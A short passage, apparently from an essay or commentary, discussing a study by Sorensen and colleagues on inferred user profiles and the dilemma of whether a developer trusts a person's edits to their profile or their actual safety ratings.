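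This reply works only if people see their profile before a system uses it. Sorensen and colleagues leave it to future work to ask people how well their profiles represent them. An edited profile might also predict ratings less accurately. Someone might delete "sensitive to harm" from their profile and still rate most conversations unsafe. The developer would then have to decide whether to trust the edit or the ratings.
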